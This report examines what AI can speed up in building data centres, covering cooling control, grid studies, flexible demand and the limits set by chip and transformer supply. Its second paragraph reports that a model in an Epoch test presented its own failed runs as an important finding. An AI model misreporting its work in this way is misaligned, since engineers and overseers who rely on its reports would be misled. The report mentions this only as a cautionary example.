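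A test by the research group Epoch AI gives some idea of how well general-purpose models handle this subject. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. Two of Anthropic's Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre, but none of the six met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Epoch studies data centres from the outside, using evidence such as satellite images and permits. Analysing a finished site this way requires some of the same knowledge as designing one, but the analyst does not have to work out the piping or cooling.

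Epoch's grading was stricter than that of most benchmarks. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round in which graders held the models' work to the same requirements as an employee's. The best models met 65 per cent of those requirements, but Epoch would still have rejected or revised every piece of work. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit too low, so 22 per cent of its runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was studying. A design agent that misread a failed heat simulation in the same way could send engineers to fix a hot spot that does not exist, or hide a real one.

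### How Google's cooling control works

Google began using AI to run its cooling long before language models could do this. In 2016 Google DeepMind reported that recommendations from neural networks had cut the energy used for cooling at a Google data centre by 40 per cent. Operators carried out these recommendations themselves, but in 2018 the company described a newer system that controlled the cooling automatically.

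The system chooses set points, which are targets such as a water temperature or a fan speed that ordinary controllers then maintain. Every five minutes it went through these steps:

1. It collected readings from thousands of sensors in the cooling plant.
2. Neural networks predicted how different combinations of set points would affect future energy use.
3. The system discarded combinations that would break a safety limit or whose effects it could not predict confidently, and chose the one with the lowest predicted energy use.
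4. A separate control system at the data centre checked the choice against the operators' limits before applying it.

If a check failed or the connection dropped, the plant went back to its ordinary rules. Operators could also switch off the AI control at any time.

The choice in step 3 can be written as

minimise predicted energy, subject to predicted temperature + safety margin ≤ limit

The next table applies this rule to four options, using invented figures and a limit of 27 °C for the air entering the servers.

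| Option | Chillers | Fans and pumps | Total | Hottest server inlet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current settings | 900 kW | 300 kW | 1,200 kW | 24.0 °C |
| Cool the tower water further | 800 kW | 350 kW | 1,150 kW | 24.0 °C |
| Also supply air 2 °C warmer | 690 kW | 350 kW | 1,040 kW | 26.8 °C |
| Also supply air 3 °C warmer | 640 kW | 350 kW | 990 kW | 27.8 °C |

The last option uses the least energy but exceeds the limit. Without a safety margin, the system would choose the third, which saves 160 kilowatts. With a margin of 0.5 °C, it would count that option as 27.3 °C and choose the second, which saves 50 kilowatts. A more accurate model needs a smaller margin, so better predictions can save energy even if the plant does not change.

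Google DeepMind put the average saving from automatic control at about 30 per cent, up from 12 per cent when it first switched the system on. The company had restricted the settings the system could choose, which may be one reason the saving was lower than in 2016.

Outsiders could not check these results. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that Lazic and colleagues criticised the 40 per cent claim in 2018 because it lacked peer review and others could not reproduce it. The figure also depends on how well the cooling ran before, and Google did not publish enough detail to assess its earlier performance.

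The 2016 result may not be an example of reinforcement learning, though it is often described as an early success for the method. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count Google's data-centre cooling as reinforcement learning without a public primary source showing that it was. The process described above is closer to predictive control, in which a model forecasts the effect of each setting and a search picks the best one. A reinforcement-learning controller instead learns from rewards which actions work well in the long run. Operators may find predictive control easier to trust because they can compare each forecast with what happened.

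### Trials since then

Training a controller by trial and error is impractical in a working data centre. *Agile Reinforcement Learning through Separable Neural Architecture and Applications* (2026) points out that each attempt in its simulated building covers a full year, and that operators cannot run thousands of them. Operators could tolerate some wasted energy during training, but not an overheated hall of accelerators. Researchers therefore train controllers in simulators or on records of past operation.

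The second approach is offline reinforcement learning. Its main difficulty is that the records contain only the settings operators used. If nobody ever ran the fans at half speed on a hot day, the records don't show what would happen, and the controller may wrongly predict a large saving. Good methods keep it close to the recorded settings unless the evidence for a change is strong.

*Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* cites the best recent field result, from Zhan and colleagues (2025). They used offline reinforcement learning to control the air-cooling units in a working data centre and saved 14 to 21 per cent of the cooling energy. They report 2,000 hours of experiments without breaking any safety limit. That is long enough to rule out one unusually good week as the explanation for the savings, but too short to cover every season.

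Trials in other buildings produced somewhat smaller savings. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes live 2022 experiments that DeepMind and Google ran in two commercial buildings with Trane Technologies, a supplier of building controls. The controller set twelve values at once and could also switch equipment on and off. With only five possible levels for each value, there would be about 244 million combinations, far more than an operator could compare. When no available action was safe, the controller switched the plant back to its existing rules. It saved about 9 per cent of the energy in one building and 13 per cent in the other. Demand for cooling changed as people came and went, which made these buildings harder to control than a data centre in that respect.

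*Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review, concludes that evidence from real deployments lags behind the algorithms. Many papers report how accurately a model forecasts temperature or workload but do not measure the energy saved. The review describes cooling-cost reductions in the low double digits compared with manually configured settings, but those settings are a weak baseline if nobody had tuned them for years.

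A simpler method might achieve much of the same saving. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* argues for classical gradient-based optimisation, which calculates how a small change in each setting would affect energy use, then adjusts the settings in the direction that saves the most. Engineers can follow every step, and the method suits cooling equipment whose behaviour changes smoothly. However, it needs a good physical model of the plant, while a learned controller can pick up behaviour that nobody has described in equations.

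### Liquid cooling

Most of this evidence comes from air cooling and central chillers. In a liquid-cooled hall, the controller can also adjust the temperature and flow of the liquid sent to each group of servers. *LC-Opt* (2025) is a benchmark for this task, built on a simulation of the cooling system for Oak Ridge's Frontier supercomputer. It compares reinforcement learning with standard control rules from ASHRAE, the American society of heating and cooling engineers. The table shows the change in power relative to control under those rules.

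| What the AI controls | Time within the ideal temperature range | Cooling-tower power | Cooling power at the racks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (standard rules) | 76.9% | – | – |
| Cooling towers only | 79.2% | +3.9% | −0.1% |
| Liquid to the servers, without valves | 64.9% | −8.3% | −13.3% |
| Liquid to the servers, with valves | 77.1% | −8.4% | −10.0% |

The controller saved the most power at the racks without the valves, but it kept the servers at the right temperature much less often. With the valves, it could send more liquid to busy servers and less to idle ones, so it saved 10 per cent without making temperatures worse. The standard rules wasted cooling on idle servers while others ran too hot. A job scheduler could also reduce this problem by spreading the work more evenly.

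These savings are simulated, and a real system would also have to cope with sticking valves, faulty sensors and blocked pipes. Liquid cooling also leaves less time to react. If 50 litres of water were circulating through a 142-kilowatt rack and the heat exchanger failed, the water would warm by about 0.7 °C per second, or 30 °C in under 45 seconds. A controller that chose new settings every five minutes, as Google's did in 2018, would be too slow to help. Simple local controls therefore have to open valves, start spare pumps or shut down the rack, whatever the AI system has chosen.

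Developers can test some of these failures in a digital twin. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) proposes using twins to make AI control reliable enough for working data centres. Operators can use a twin to see what a new setting would do before applying it to the real plant, and they can simulate a pump failure without damaging equipment. But a dangerous setting will look safe in the twin if the twin and the controller are built on the same mistaken assumption, so a twin can't replace sensors and independent safety limits.

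### How much cooling control can save

Engineers measure a data centre's overhead by its power usage effectiveness (PUE):

PUE = total energy used by the site / energy that reaches the computing equipment

A PUE of 1.10 means for every unit of energy that reaches the computing equipment, the site uses another 0.10 units on cooling, electrical losses, lighting and so on. Even a perfect design could save only that 0.10, which is 0.10 / 1.10 = 9.1 per cent of total energy. If cooling accounts for 0.08 of that 0.10, cutting cooling energy by 40 per cent saves 0.032 / 1.10 = 2.9 per cent of the total.

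Less efficient sites can save more energy. At a PUE of 1.50, of which cooling accounts for 0.40, the same 40 per cent cut would save 10.7 per cent of total energy. *Agile Reinforcement Learning through Separable Neural Architecture and Applications* cites International Energy Agency figures that put cooling at between 7 and 30 per cent of a data centre's energy use. At those shares, the savings that Zhan and colleagues measured would be between 1 and 6 per cent of the total.

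Google's cooling savings are also smaller as a share of total energy. In 2016 Google DeepMind said that its 40 per cent cut in cooling energy was equivalent to a 15 per cent cut in overhead, after accounting for electrical losses and other inefficiencies. At a PUE of 1.10, a 15 per cent cut in overhead would save about 1.4 per cent of total energy.

These savings are also small compared with the growth in demand. In the same figures, the International Energy Agency estimates that data centres used 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024 and projects that they will use 945 by 2030. A 6 per cent saving at every data centre in 2030 would come to about 57 terawatt-hours, roughly a ninth of the increase.

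The money saved is also modest for the owner of an AI data centre. A campus drawing 200 megawatts all year at $60 per megawatt-hour would spend about $105 million on electricity, so a 2.9 per cent saving would be worth $3 million a year. By comparison, a 1 per cent gain from better kernels would be worth about $11 million a year in computing equipment, if the equipment lasted five years.

Cooling control is worth more where the grid connection limits how many chips a site can run. The representative campus in the cost estimate uses 33 of its 200 megawatts for purposes other than computing. If 25 of those went to cooling and AI control saved 40 per cent of that, the owner could use the 10 megawatts saved to run and cool about 60 more racks. But the saving would have to hold on the hottest afternoon of the year, when the chillers run closest to capacity. A saving made mostly in mild weather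 would lower the electricity bill without making room for more racks.

PUE can also be a misleading target for an AI controller. The fans inside servers count as computing equipment, so any energy they waste lowers the PUE. Suppose a hall uses 100 units of energy for computing equipment and 10 for overhead. A controller lets the air get warmer, which cuts the overhead to 8 but makes the server fans speed up and use 3 more units. PUE improves from 1.10 to about 1.08, while total energy rises from 110 to 111.

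Liquid cooling can have the opposite effect, lowering total energy use while raising PUE. If it removed 8 units of server-fan energy from the original hall and left the overhead at 10, total energy would fall from 110 to 102, but PUE would rise from 1.10 to about 1.11. An operator can avoid both problems by setting the controller to minimise the site's total electricity use for a given amount of computing.

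## Power supply: generation, grid connection and flexible demand

Even an efficient data centre has to get its power from the grid or an on-site plant. AI could speed up the studies that grid operators do before they connect a new power station or data centre, and the calculations they use to decide which power stations run. Software can also slow a data centre's computing during the few hours a year when the grid is short of power. Companies have tested this on real accelerators, though mostly in small clusters, and have begun to write it into large supply contracts.

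### What a connection study computes

Before a large plant or data centre connects, engineers check whether the existing lines and equipment could cope with it. PJM's *Transition Cycle 2, Phase II System Impact Study Results* (2026), a set of answers for developers, lists the main calculations:

- A load-flow analysis works out how much power each line would carry. PJM repeats it for the summer peak, the winter peak and periods of light demand.
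- A short-circuit analysis works out how much current would rush into a fault, and so whether the circuit breakers could interrupt it.
- A transient stability analysis, which only some projects need, simulates the seconds after a fault to see whether the generators would stay in step with each other.

If a new plant would overload a line, its developer usually has to pay for an upgrade. Each study therefore depends on the projects ahead of it. Suppose a line has room for 100 megawatts and three developers each want to connect a 60-megawatt plant. The first plant fits, but the second would overload the line, so its developer has to pay. If the first developer then withdraws, the second plant fits without an upgrade and the third would overload the line instead, so engineers have to redo the studies for both.

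Withdrawals were common because developers could apply for projects they might never build. POWER Magazine reports that PJM used to study applications in order of arrival, which let speculative projects pile up and slowed the studies for years. Some developers who applied between October 2020 and March 2021 were still receiving study results in June 2026. Across the United States, 2,600 gigawatts of projects were waiting at the end of 2023, more than twice the capacity of all existing American power stations, according to Google's *Our investment in AI-powered solutions for the electric grid*.

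These queues are for generators. A data centre normally applies to its local utility, but it still depends on generators being connected to the grid, because a region without enough power stations can't supply it.

### What Google and PJM have delivered

In April 2025 Google and Tapestry, a grid-software project at Google's parent company Alphabet, agreed to build AI tools for PJM. POWER Magazine reported that the tools would check applications, combine PJM's separate databases of the grid into one model and help connect wind, solar and storage. A single model would spare PJM's engineers from having to copy every change in one model into all the others.

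The best-documented result so far comes from HyperQ, an agent that checks grid connection applications for errors and missing information. Some applications run to 6,000 pages. Latitude Media's *Tapestry is using AI to help PJM clear its interconnection backlog* reports that HyperQ checks them in minutes, while such checks normally take weeks.

PJM used HyperQ in the first round of its reformed process. Developers submitted 811 proposals by the April 2026 deadline, and PJM accepted 715 for study, totalling 201.5 gigawatts, according to PJM's *Over 700 New Generation Projects Accepted Into First Cycle* (2026). PJM also reports that it has no backlog left from earlier queues.

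HyperQ probably contributed little to clearing the backlog. PJM began its reform in July 2023 and now requires deposits and proof that developers control their sites. When it announced the work with Google, it had only 67 gigawatts left to process out of about 200 in the transition to the new system (PJM, 2025). PJM says it will evaluate HyperQ's effect during the current round, so it has no measured gain to report yet.

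Checking applications is also a small part of the process. PJM expects the studies themselves to take one to two years. If HyperQ removed a four-week check from an 18-month process, the process would be about 5 per cent shorter.

Automating the studies could save much more. pv magazine USA's *Grid operator PJM enters collaboration to streamline interconnection applications* (2025) quotes a letter from David Rosner, a member of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, about the SUGAR software at MISO, the grid operator for much of the Midwest. SUGAR took 10 days to reproduce a study that had taken nearly two years by hand, "arriving at largely similar results". It may have benefited from data that engineers had cleaned up while doing the original study. Small differences in the results could also matter a great deal to a developer if they changed who had to pay for an upgrade. SUGAR mainly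 automates conventional grid calculations, so its speed is better evidence for automation in general than for machine learning.

Faster studies don't guarantee more power stations. PJM has signed connection agreements for 51 gigawatts of plants that are not yet running, and many of them have stalled over permits and equipment or will never be built.

### Choosing which power stations run

Once power stations are connected, the grid operator has to decide how much each should produce. This is the optimal power flow problem:

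minimise the total cost of generation, subject to

- supply = demand + losses at every point on the grid
- flow on each line ≤ the line's limit
- voltage at each point within its limits

The operator can choose how much each station produces but not which lines the power takes. Suppose three towns, A, B and C, are joined in a triangle by identical lines. Two thirds of the power that A sends to C takes the direct line, and one third goes through B. Customers in C need 360 megawatts. A power station in A can supply it for $20 per megawatt-hour and one in C for $50. The direct line can carry at most 200 megawatts.

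| Output in A | Output in C | Flow on the direct line | Cost per hour | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 360 MW | 0 MW | 240 MW | $7,200 | No |
| 306 MW | 54 MW | 204 MW | $8,820 | No |
| 300 MW | 60 MW | 200 MW | $9,000 | Yes |
| 270 MW | 90 MW | 180 MW | $9,900 | Yes |

The best answer is 300 megawatts from A. An answer 2 per cent higher looks $180 an hour cheaper but breaks the limit, so engineers call it infeasible. If an operator used it, the line would heat up and sag, and could touch a tree. Protective equipment would then disconnect the line, and its power would shift to other lines, which might overload in turn. A chain of failures like this cut off power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada in 2003.

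A real grid has thousands of connection points, and because it runs on alternating current, voltages and flows affect each other in ways that make the equations much harder to solve. Operators need new answers every few minutes as demand changes, so they often solve a simplified version and correct the result afterwards. A neural network could learn from many solved cases and then produce an answer in one step, much as a surrogate predicts the temperatures in a hall. But its answers would be approximate, so they could easily fall just outside a limit.

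Google DeepMind reported in May 2026 that AlphaEvolve had greatly reduced this problem. Google had trained a graph neural network, the kind AlphaChip uses, to solve the alternating-current version. The network found feasible answers in 14 per cent of cases before AlphaEvolve's changes and in more than 88 per cent afterwards.

The remaining failures would be unacceptable if an operator applied the answers without checking them. However, a program can check each answer quickly by calculating the flows and comparing them with the limits, and a conventional solver can take over when the check fails. Suppose the solver takes 60 seconds and the neural network, including the check, takes 0.1 seconds. If 14 per cent of the answers are feasible, the average time would be about 52 seconds. If 88 per cent are feasible, it would be about 7 seconds, or eight times as fast as using the solver alone.

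Google DeepMind does not say how large the test grids were, how close the answers came to the lowest possible cost or whether any grid operator uses the model. The improvement to the model is promising but has had no known effect on a working grid.

### Making room with a few hours of lower demand

Planners usually assume that a data centre will draw full power at all times, including the busiest hour of the year. On that assumption, the grid has no room for gigawatt-scale AI data centres in its busiest hours without upgrades, according to the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI). But those hours are rare. By 15 October 2026, the grid operator PJM had called on demand response, in which customers agree to use less power when supplies are tight, on only nine days that year (EconoTimes, *PJM Uses Demand Response on Nine Days Amid Rising Data Center Load*, 2026).

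Suppose a regional grid can supply 10,000 megawatts, and existing customers need 9,700 in the busiest hour. A planner could connect a 300-megawatt data centre that always drew full power. If existing demand exceeds 9,600 megawatts for only 200 hours a year, the planner could instead connect a 400-megawatt data centre that cut its power use by 25 per cent during those hours. It would draw 300 megawatts in the busiest hour, bringing the total to 10,000. The cuts would add up to 20,000 megawatt-hours a year, about 0.6 per cent of the energy the data centre would otherwise use, and the grid could support a data centre a third larger without a new line or power station.

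*Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues, 2025) cites studies that apply similar reasoning to the whole United States, according to which cutting data-centre power by roughly 25 per cent for up to 200 hours a year could make room for up to 100 gigawatts of new data centres. Two hundred hours is 2.3 per cent of the year, not "far less than 1%" as the paper states. The 0.6 per cent in the example above is a share of energy, not time.

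The 25 per cent figure can also be misleading, because the grid in the example had 300 megawatts to spare in its busiest hour. The next table shows the same 400-megawatt data centre on a grid where existing customers sometimes use all the capacity.

| Existing demand | Hours a year | Power left for the data centre | Cut it has to make |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 MW | 20 | 0 MW | 100% |
| 9,800 MW | 30 | 200 MW | 50% |
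| 9,640 MW | 150 | 360 MW | 10% |
| 9,600 MW or less | 8,560 | 400 MW or more | None |

The average cut over the 200 hours is again 25 per cent, so the data centre gives up the same amount of energy. But for 20 hours it has to stop completely or run on its own batteries and generators, because slowing some of the jobs would not be enough. A national total is also a poor guide to any one site, because a local line may be full while the region has spare power.

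### The Phoenix trial

Colangelo and colleagues work for Emerald AI, a start-up founded in 2024, and its partners in the trial. Their software, Emerald Conductor, reduces a cluster's power use by changing how it runs jobs. Users first assign each job to a tier by how much delay they can accept.

| Tier | Largest slowdown allowed, averaged over 3 to 6 hours | Examples from the trial |
|---|---|---|
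| Flex 0 | None | Inference for users who can't wait |
| Flex 1 | 10% | Some other inference |
| Flex 2 | 25% | Some fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) |
| Flex 3 | 50% | Training new models |

Conductor can save power in three ways. It can pause a job after saving its progress, give the job fewer GPUs, or cap the power of each GPU. A cap often costs little speed, because the GPU lowers its voltage along with its clock rate. The power that a chip uses for switching is roughly proportional to

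voltage² × clock rate

so lowering both by 10 per cent leaves 0.9³, or 73 per cent, of the switching power. Colangelo and colleagues found that moderate caps slowed jobs only slightly but that tighter ones cost much more speed, especially for training new models.

Before changing anything, Conductor uses a simulator to predict how each option would affect power and speed. Its power predictions were typically within about 4.5 per cent of the measured values. Simple rules then distribute the slowdown. One rule starts with the most flexible jobs, so that fewer are slowed, and another spreads the slowdown in proportion to what each job can tolerate. AI therefore plays a fairly small part in the control system, mainly in predicting the effects.

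The trial used 256 Nvidia A100 GPUs in an Oracle data centre in Phoenix, Arizona. On two days in May 2025 when local demand was near its peak, Conductor had to cut the cluster's power by 25 per cent and hold it there for three hours, making each change over 15 minutes. Power also had to stay below its original level after the event, since a rebound could have caused a second peak. Conductor met these targets both times. Across 33 experiments with 212 jobs, it kept every job within its permitted slowdown.

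The result depended on having enough flexible work. In one mix of jobs, 26 of the 32 servers were training or fine-tuning models, and the other six ran inference that Conductor could not slow. If all the servers drew the same power, the 26 would have had to cut theirs by 31 per cent to reduce the total by 25 per cent. In another mix, 14 servers ran protected inference, so the other 18 would have had to cut theirs by 44 per cent. A data centre that only answered live requests could not save power this way without moving some requests elsewhere.

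The conditions also favoured the software. The researchers worked with industry partners to choose representative jobs and their tiers, and measured each job's behaviour in advance. 256 GPUs at 400 watts each draw about 100 kilowatts, so the cut was around 25 kilowatts, less than a fifth of what one of Nvidia's current racks draws.

### Later trials

A test in London in December 2025 was harder. Over five days, EPRI and the British grid company National Grid sent 22 requests to a cluster of 96 newer GPUs that drew about 130 kilowatts (Williams, Colangelo and colleagues, 2026, *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers*). Some requests arrived without warning, and this time the software did not know when jobs would start or finish. The requests included more than 200 power targets, and the software met all of them.

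One request recreated a sudden loss of generation after a lightning strike in 2019, and the cluster cut its power by about 30 per cent within 40 seconds. Other requests were for cuts of 10 to 40 per cent lasting two to ten hours. The most important jobs kept nearly their full speed while flexible ones were delayed. However, the jobs Williams and colleagues list are training, fine-tuning and batch inference, which can all be delayed more easily than a chatbot's replies to a user.

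Emerald AI also tested whether work that can't be delayed could be moved to another site. It used two clusters of 80 GPUs each, one in Virginia and one in Illinois, both running the same language model. When the company limited the power in Virginia, software sent about 10 per cent of the requests to Illinois. The requests came from a benchmark program, not real users, but users in Virginia would have waited on average about 30 milliseconds longer for an answer to begin, which hardly anyone would notice. Moving work requires idle GPUs at the second site and spare power on its grid.

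In 2026 Emerald AI and Nvidia ran a test in Hillsboro, Oregon. A company announcement on Latitude Media, *Emerald AI integrates with NVIDIA DSX Flex*, calls it their largest joint demonstration to date. The test cluster cut its power use by 20 per cent in simulated weather emergencies, according to Construction Dive. The partners planned to open a 96-megawatt data centre in Manassas, Virginia, in late 2026 to test the method at scale. It would be more than 700 times as large as the London cluster.

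Emerald AI has a clear interest in these results. It raised $150 million in August 2026 and promotes the 100-gigawatt estimate, according to *The fix for AI's power problem is turning it down* (Dina, 2026). Nvidia, which took part in the trials, is an investor. But utilities set the targets in the Phoenix trial and grid partners sent the requests in London, so the results are more credible than those of a test the company had designed alone.

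### Contracts for whole campuses

Google has moved furthest from trials to regular contracts. In *A new milestone for smart, affordable electricity growth*, Google says its long-term agreements with American utilities now include 1 gigawatt of demand response, which it provides by limiting or shifting machine-learning jobs. For this it can use a system it built in 2020, originally to run jobs where and when renewable power was plentiful. E&E News' *How Google turned its climate program into an AI booster* reports that utilities have agreed to supply Google's data centres if they use less power at peak times, which helps Google connect them sooner.

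OpenAI has made a similar agreement for a planned campus in Effingham County, Georgia, that will need about 3,200 megawatts. Under a 25-year contract, Georgia Power (2026) will be able to reduce the supply by up to 1,000 megawatts at certain times. That is a cut of 31 per cent, about the same percentage as in London but roughly 25,000 times as much power.

Geman (2026) reports in *OpenAI pledges data center power cuts* that OpenAI wants to make this kind of flexibility standard at the campuses it develops. The industry used to insist on having power 99.999 per cent of the time, which allows about five minutes of outages a year. OpenAI's head of energy policy told Geman that he didn't think anybody was still defending that standard.

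The main reason for an owner to accept power cuts is to connect to the grid sooner. The representative 200-megawatt campus has $5.6 billion of computing equipment that lasts five years, so each hour of full operation uses up about $128,000 of the equipment's value. Cutting computing by 25 per cent for 200 hours a year would waste about $6.4 million of that value, while the electricity saved would be worth only $0.6 million at $60 per megawatt-hour. Ordinary discounts on the bill are therefore unlikely to persuade an owner, and Portland General Electric, the utility in the Oregon test, told Construction Dive the same. But connecting a year sooner would give the owner an extra year's use of equipment that costs about $1.1 billion a year.

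Utilities and data-centre owners still disagree about who should control the cuts. Silicon Valley Power, a utility in California, insists that customers who want a faster connection let the utility open the circuit breaker. Owners prefer to reduce power gradually, because a sudden cut could damage expensive hardware.

Sudden cuts in demand can also harm the grid. *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (Savalia, 2026) reports that in 2026, data centres in PJM's region dropped 3 gigawatts of demand within seconds. When demand falls that quickly, power stations briefly produce too much, and voltage and frequency rise. A flexible data centre therefore has to reduce its power at an agreed rate and stay connected through brief disturbances instead of switching to its own supply.

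### AI in designing power plants and batteries

AI has contributed less to the design of new power plants, and much of the work is still in simulation or on paper. Fusion research has some of the best experimental results. A tokamak, the most common type of fusion machine, uses magnets to keep extremely hot gas from touching and damaging its walls. In 2022 DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center trained a reinforcement-learning controller in a simulator and used it to run the 19 magnetic coils of a real tokamak in Lausanne. In 2024 a group led from Princeton used a similar method on a tokamak in San Diego to predict a common instability up to 300 milliseconds ahead and avoid it.

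Both controllers worked on real research machines, but people had designed those machines, and neither machine generates electricity. Better control could let engineers design a smaller or more powerful reactor, because they could leave less margin for instabilities. They would still have to solve problems that a controller can't, such as finding wall materials that survive years of neutron bombardment.

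In conventional nuclear power, companies mainly use language models to work on documents. In 2025, Microsoft and Idaho National Laboratory announced a tool that assembles the engineering and safety reports for a reactor's licence application. These applications can run to thousands of pages, so the tool could save a lot of time. But it only compiles analyses that engineers have already done, and people have to check the result, because a plausible-looking error could be costly if a regulator found it late and more serious if nobody found it.

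AI-assisted battery research has moved from predicting materials to making laboratory samples. In 2024 Microsoft and Pacific Northwest National Laboratory described a search through about 32 million candidate materials for a solid electrolyte, the part of a battery that carries ions between its two ends. AI models quickly discarded most of them, and slower physical calculations helped narrow the rest to 18. The researchers made one that could use up to 70 per cent less lithium than comparable materials and tested it in small cells. The search did not predict whether a battery made with the material could be charged thousands of times or manufactured cheaply, and a data centre would need both.

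## What faster design cannot shorten

Once a chip is designed, a factory still has to make it, and the chip needs a building with power. Faster design leaves most of the wait for manufacturing, construction and power unchanged, so the whole project speeds up by much less than the design work does.

### Amdahl's law for a chip generation

Amdahl's law, which explains why a much faster kernel shortened Gemini's training by only 1 per cent, also applies to chip projects. Let *T* be the time from the first idea to chips in service, *p* the share of that time spent on design, and *s* the factor by which AI speeds up design. Design then takes *pT*/*s* instead of *pT*, while the other stages still take (1 − *p*)*T*. Dividing the old total by the new one gives

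speed-up of the whole project = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

The speed-up cannot exceed 1 / (1 − *p*), however large *s* becomes. As an illustration, if design takes 18 months, fabrication and bring-up take 9, and deployment takes another 9, then *p* is one half.

| Design speed | Design time | Total time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| As before | 18 months | 36 months | 1 |
| Twice as fast | 9 months | 27 months | 1.33 |
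| Ten times as fast | 1.8 months | 19.8 months | 1.82 |
| Instant | 0 | 18 months | 2 |

OpenAI's Jalapeño chip took about 12 months to go from architecture concept to tape-out, and 9 more to reach its first public results. Shan and colleagues expect most of the output to come at the end of 2027, 16 months after those results. On that forecast, the whole process takes 37 months. Instant design would have cut it to 25, making it only about 1.5 times as fast. If design had taken the 18 to 24 months that Futurum Group considers fast, volume production would have come 6 to 12 months later.

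Companies can release chips more often by overlapping generations. In the illustrative example, a company that starts each design when the previous one goes to the factory can release a chip every 18 months, although each takes 36. With instant design, it could release one every 9 months. But each chip would still need 18 months to reach service, so engineers would have to finish designing its successor before it had run in a data centre.

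### Time in the chip factory

A factory builds a chip in layers, each with its own mask, and measures its speed in days per mask layer. According to ECIA, an electronics trade association, a 28-nanometre chip has 40 to 50 mask layers and a 5-nanometre chip could have 100. A common rule of thumb is 1.5 to 2 days per layer, or 60 to 100 days for the 28-nanometre chip and 150 to 200 for the 5-nanometre chip. OpenAI's Jalapeño, a 3-nanometre chip, roughly fits this pattern. OpenAI had spent only three months testing silicon by late August 2026, so the first chips must have arrived about six months after tape-out.

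Wafers spend part of their production time waiting for machines, and a factory can move an urgent batch ahead of the rest. Better scheduling could shorten the waits, but the heating, etching and deposition steps would still take time.

A re-spin sends the design through the factory again. One six-month repeat would lengthen the illustrative project to 42 months, and instant design would then make it 1.75 times as fast instead of twice as fast. AI could save factory time without changing the factory, because better verification would avoid some repeats. Few chip projects succeed on their first silicon, so there is plenty of room for improvement.

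A chip company also needs a place in the factory's schedule. TSMC had raised its 3-nanometre capacity to between 160,000 and 175,000 wafers a month by the second quarter of 2026 and still could not meet demand, according to TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight* (2026). SemiWiki reports TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, as saying that a new factory takes two to three years to build and another one to two to reach full output, with "no shortcuts". TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings* lists new 3-nanometre factories due to start volume production in Taiwan and Arizona in 2027 and in Japan in 2028, and forecasts that supply will stay tight for about three years.

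Factories that make the most advanced chips need extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines to print the finest patterns. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines, and in the mid-2020s it delivered a few dozen a year. Finishing a chip design sooner does not increase that supply.

### Packaging and memory

An accelerator's computing silicon sits beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) on a shared base. TSMC assembles them using a process called CoWoS, which is a separate bottleneck. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and Intel tout chips built in America* reports that all of TSMC's CoWoS capacity is in Taiwan, so Nvidia silicon made in Arizona travels about 7,000 miles for packaging. The flight adds little time compared with months in the factory, but a second silicon factory in Arizona does not help if the packaging lines are full. Futurum Group says Jalapeño competes for those lines with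 Google's TPUs and Meta's chips.

Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all HBM. The scarcest component determines how many accelerators a company can build. A company with computing silicon for 100,000 chips, packaging for 80,000 and memory for 60,000 can finish only 60,000. Epoch AI notes that completed AI chips usually go on sale weeks or months after factories have made their main parts.

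Engineers can design around a memory shortage by choosing an older type of memory or using fewer stacks, though this usually makes the chip slower. OpenAI chose the newest memory for its Jalapeño chip, which therefore competes with Nvidia's Rubin for that memory as well as for TSMC's 3-nanometre capacity.

### Transformers and turbines

For the building and its power supply, developers can place many orders at once. The waits then overlap instead of adding up, and the slowest item sets the opening date:

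time to opening = the longest of (building, transformers, power source, grid connection)

Global Data Center Hub's *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer* (2026) gives average transformer waits from a survey by the research firm Wood Mackenzie. Penrod's *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing* (2026) reports the turbine figure, which comes from Siemens Energy.

| Item | Time needed in 2026 |
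|---|---|
| Data centre building | About 24 months |
| Large power transformer | 128 weeks (about 29 months) |
| Transformer joining a power station to the grid | 144 weeks (about 33 months) |
| Large gas turbine | 36 months or more |

A developer who ordered a transformer on the day construction began would finish the building about five months before the transformer arrived. Building two months faster would only lengthen the wait. Designing the site two months faster would help if the developer could then order the transformer sooner, but many developers already order equipment before they have a customer. Chevron, for example, ordered seven large turbines roughly two years before it signed the contract to supply Microsoft with their electricity.

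Two newly finished data centres in Silicon Valley could not start operating because the equipment to supply their electricity was unavailable (Bazilian and Baker, 2025, *Supply-chain delays, rising equipment prices threaten power grid*).

Transformer production is hard to speed up because each utility orders to its own specifications and much of the work is skilled manual labour. In *A Transformer Shortage Threatens the Age of Electricity*, Gordon (2026) adds that the United States has only one producer of the special steel for transformer cores, and expects the shortage to last through 2030. A Johns Hopkins University study found that waits for transformers had grown from about six months to more than two years in roughly four years. *US power grid faces looming crisis over energy roadblock* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that the country could be nearly 15 per cent short of transformers by 2030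 if demand grows quickly.

The queue for gas turbines is longer still. GE Vernova (2026) had 116 gigawatts under contract in July, nearly six years of output at its current rate of 20 gigawatts a year. Of these, 53 gigawatts were orders and 63 were reservations for production slots, which customers might still give up. Data centres accounted for only about a fifth of the total, so even a sharp fall in their orders would leave a long queue. Jaffe (2026) reports backlogs of 69 gigawatts at Siemens Energy and 35 at Mitsubishi, the other two large manufacturers. Siemens Energy thinks high demand could last through 2035, according to Penrod (2026).

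### Grid connection, permits and skilled workers

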